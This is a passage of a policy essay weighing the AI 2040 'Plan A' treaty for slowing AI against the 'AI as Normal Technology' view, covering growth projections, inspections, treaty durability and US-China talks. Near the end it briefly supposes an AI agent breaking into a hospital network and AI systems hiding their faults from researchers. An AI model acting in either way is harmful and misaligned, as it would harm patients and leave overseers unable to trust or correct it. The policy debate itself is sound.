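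This is probably the least convincing part of the plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is a soft target. Someone would also have to decide when the deal was over. If monitoring showed that some chips were missing, that person would have to judge whether it was an accounting error or the start of a secret project, and a wrong answer could destroy a large part of both economies.

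### Growth and jobs during the slowdown

Growth would still be fast during the slowdown. Even if AI abilities stayed fixed, the number of AI workers could double once or twice a year as factories produced more chips and robots. Under the plan, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments then use a cap-and-trade system for computing power and robots to limit growth to roughly one doubling a year. They fear that unequal growth could start another arms race. If one country's economy grew by 150% a year and another's by 100%, the ratio of the first to the second would increase about ninefold in ten years.

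According to a footnote in the plan, world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The government sells permits for computing power and robots and shares the revenue among citizens as a dividend. Astral Codex Ten gives the dividend as $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. The rest of the rise would have to come from citizens getting a much larger share of income or from the price adjustment.

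Kokotajlo expects people to be happy about the wealth but to find the social changes "very bewildering and scary". He thinks the social changes will be slower than the economic ones because people will still think at human speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect nothing like this. An economy can't grow by 85% a year if most firms need decades to reorganise around a new technology. The plan can be useful without growth on that scale, though. Zvi finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if the effects were much smaller.

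### How far this goes beyond the joint statement

| Element of Plan A | Relation to the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Publishing research methods and training records | Extends points 8 and 11, which ask for safety reports and information about capabilities, not for code and full logs |
| Spreading strong AI among many companies and countries | Extends point 10, on diffusion, by also helping rivals reach the frontier |
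| Preventing a secret intelligence explosion | Extends point 11, which asks governments to watch for one; Plan A would also ban one that happened in public |
| Halting training, then setting a ceiling on capabilities | Goes beyond it |
| A treaty with mutual inspection | Goes beyond it |
| Destroying data centres if the deal fails | Goes beyond it |
| Capping economic growth and paying a dividend | Goes beyond it |
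| Giving AI the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040 | Goes beyond point 7, although a footnote by the three AI 2027 signatories allows for a handover after rigorous proof |

The elements in the first three rows have the widest appeal. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagrees with parts of the plan but praises its push for transparency and diffusion. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks verification and very strong transparency would be worth having even if governments carried out the rest badly.

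### The case against drastic intervention

Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor seems to have published a direct reply to Plan A, the July letter or Amodei's essay, so their likely objections are inferred from what they have written about drastic policies in general.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that risks arise mainly at deployment. If so, rules about what a bank or a power company may let AI do would be more useful than a ceiling on training, and they would still work if a treaty collapsed. The breach of Hugging Face is evidence against that view because it involved an unreleased model, though better security could have prevented the breach without any international agreement.

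If slow diffusion also makes the speed of capability gains less important, a ten-year delay would improve safety less than Kokotajlo hopes, but it would also sacrifice less. Kokotajlo guesses that if AI stopped improving today, the next 20 years would still bring changes comparable to the internet as people worked out how to use existing models. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of that, since they believe most firms have barely started working this out. Their account of diffusion therefore weakens a common objection to a slowdown, that it would deprive people of AI's benefits.

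A stronger objection concerns the powers that governments would need. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria for extraordinary measures, Plan A is clearly precautionary, and it burdens many companies that have harmed nobody. Whether it would also bypass normal democratic procedure depends on how the United States adopted it. A formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, which is a demanding democratic test. A president who couldn't get those votes might use emergency powers instead, and Congress would struggle to take them back while officials kept warning of an intelligence explosion.

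The controls could also spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Even Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the rules might have to cover consumer hardware. If production of ordinary computers and phones were on course to double, governments might cap it, require new chips to be incapable of training AI, or both.

The AI Futures Project would reply that publication limits officials as well as companies. If a regulator used AI rules to punish a company it disliked, judges and journalists could compare its decisions with the public record. A commenter on *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A* accepts that transparency might give policymakers more room to change course, but points out that it would be a very large change to start with. The public record doesn't help much if the courts defer to the government on national security.

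Plan A is not robust in the sense that both camps used for their shared policies. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, mentioning the normal-technology view, asked what the downside would be if progress were slower than expected. Alexander's post had suggested that in a world with only "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations", none of this would matter much. Another reader objected that in that world, a slowdown would delay those innovations for no reason. Zvi thinks superintelligence is likely to come soon, but tells people who disagree that they should oppose anything like Plan A.

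Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks argument may not help. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who believe a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and those, like him, who don't.

### The case that Plan A is too weak

Some critics think the plan leaves AI research much too free. The commenter on *AI 2040* who wanted security clearances for AI researchers argues that if researchers can share ideas freely, someone will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware, and that inspecting giant data centres would then achieve very little. Ideally, this commenter would close the AI laboratories.

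One of the plan's authors defended free speech and also answered that the plan does make significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Governments would limit it directly, and companies would have less reason to look for new methods because their competitors would see them immediately. Another defender of the plan informally estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, small laboratories would struggle to make the feared discovery, although it could still fall in the remaining 10%.

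Under the commenter's scheme, American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories, so both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm at the same time. Each could then run it in secret. When asked how the deal would survive this, the commenter conceded that extinction would probably follow within three years anyway, and hoped only for more time before the discovery.

Other critics want to stop AI development altogether, an approach the plan's authors call Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft treaty text for a halt that might last decades, with stages leading up to it, but acknowledges that nobody will adopt the treaty soon. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work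 as written. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and hopes that warning signs along the way would persuade leaders to switch to a complete halt.

The authors take the option of an international agreement to slow AI development seriously, but mostly reject it because they doubt a treaty would last. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they give Plan A itself about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual risk were constant, the chance would be 73% within twenty years. A treaty that needed several decades to achieve its purpose would probably fail first.

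The same number supports an objection to Plan A. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder" because it would make the race faster if the deal broke down. In a supplement, Larsen accepts that building more data centres during the deal makes sense only if moving quickly brings large benefits, verification works, and the threat to destroy the data centres is reliable. One commenter prefers a version that strictly limits the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years without building up so much computing power.

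### Where governments stand

Plan A's authors don't expect governments to adopt it. Friedman reports that individual authors gave it a 3–15% chance, while 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. The estimates may have changed between the two reports, since Lawfare says Kokotajlo had already changed his. If an adopted deal does have a 48% chance of staying in good condition for ten years, the chance that governments adopt it and keep it in that condition is somewhere between 2% and 10%. Kokotajlo also puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

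Friedman's main criticism is that assuming a wise American president doesn't test whether a plan is politically workable. President Trump has shown little interest in that role. In late September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). AI executives also disagree with one another. Altman supported Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, but ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

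According to an opinion column in Jewish World Review, official contact between the United States and China on AI safety had stopped for about two years before the two governments agreed to resume it. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to talk again by November. As of early December, they had still not agreed to limit training or let each other's inspectors into data centres.

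Many supporters of the talks don't want them to produce such an agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides regularly share information about risks without bargaining, and postpone discussing red lines until they have rebuilt some trust. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* says the US government should keep talking but avoid binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs". The institute particularly objects to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side, because it thinks AI safety talks need engineers and scientists.

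An incident channel would be useful even if Plan A never happens. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other, officials could use the channel to find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could support such a channel without believing in superintelligence.

Kokotajlo has also become less attached to starting with a treaty. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that an American slowdown would slow both countries because much of China's progress builds on American progress. One early step he suggests is requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and only 20% for research. He also suggests whistleblower protections and more expertise in government, which are already in the joint statement.

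### What would change each side's mind

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the most relevant evidence would probably be a sharp and lasting acceleration in AI progress caused by automated AI research. Even then, they could reasonably ask whether limits on development could work without permanent emergency powers. Unlike the breach of Hugging Face, a serious disaster that began inside a laboratory despite good security would also weaken their case for focusing on deployment.

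Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen would have much less reason to want a treaty if automated research hardly sped up progress, or if researchers found a reliable way to detect an AI that was hiding its faults. Other evidence would change which treaty they want. In a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they write that people should prefer a complete halt to AI development if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AIs would add little to safety research.

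A company could test whether the promised inspections are realistic by fitting the monitoring equipment to one data centre and inviting outsiders to try to hide a training run there. No treaty would be needed. Plan A would lose its basis if the inspections failed to detect the run. If they succeeded, a slowdown would be harder to dismiss as impossible to enforce, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the powers involved would remain.
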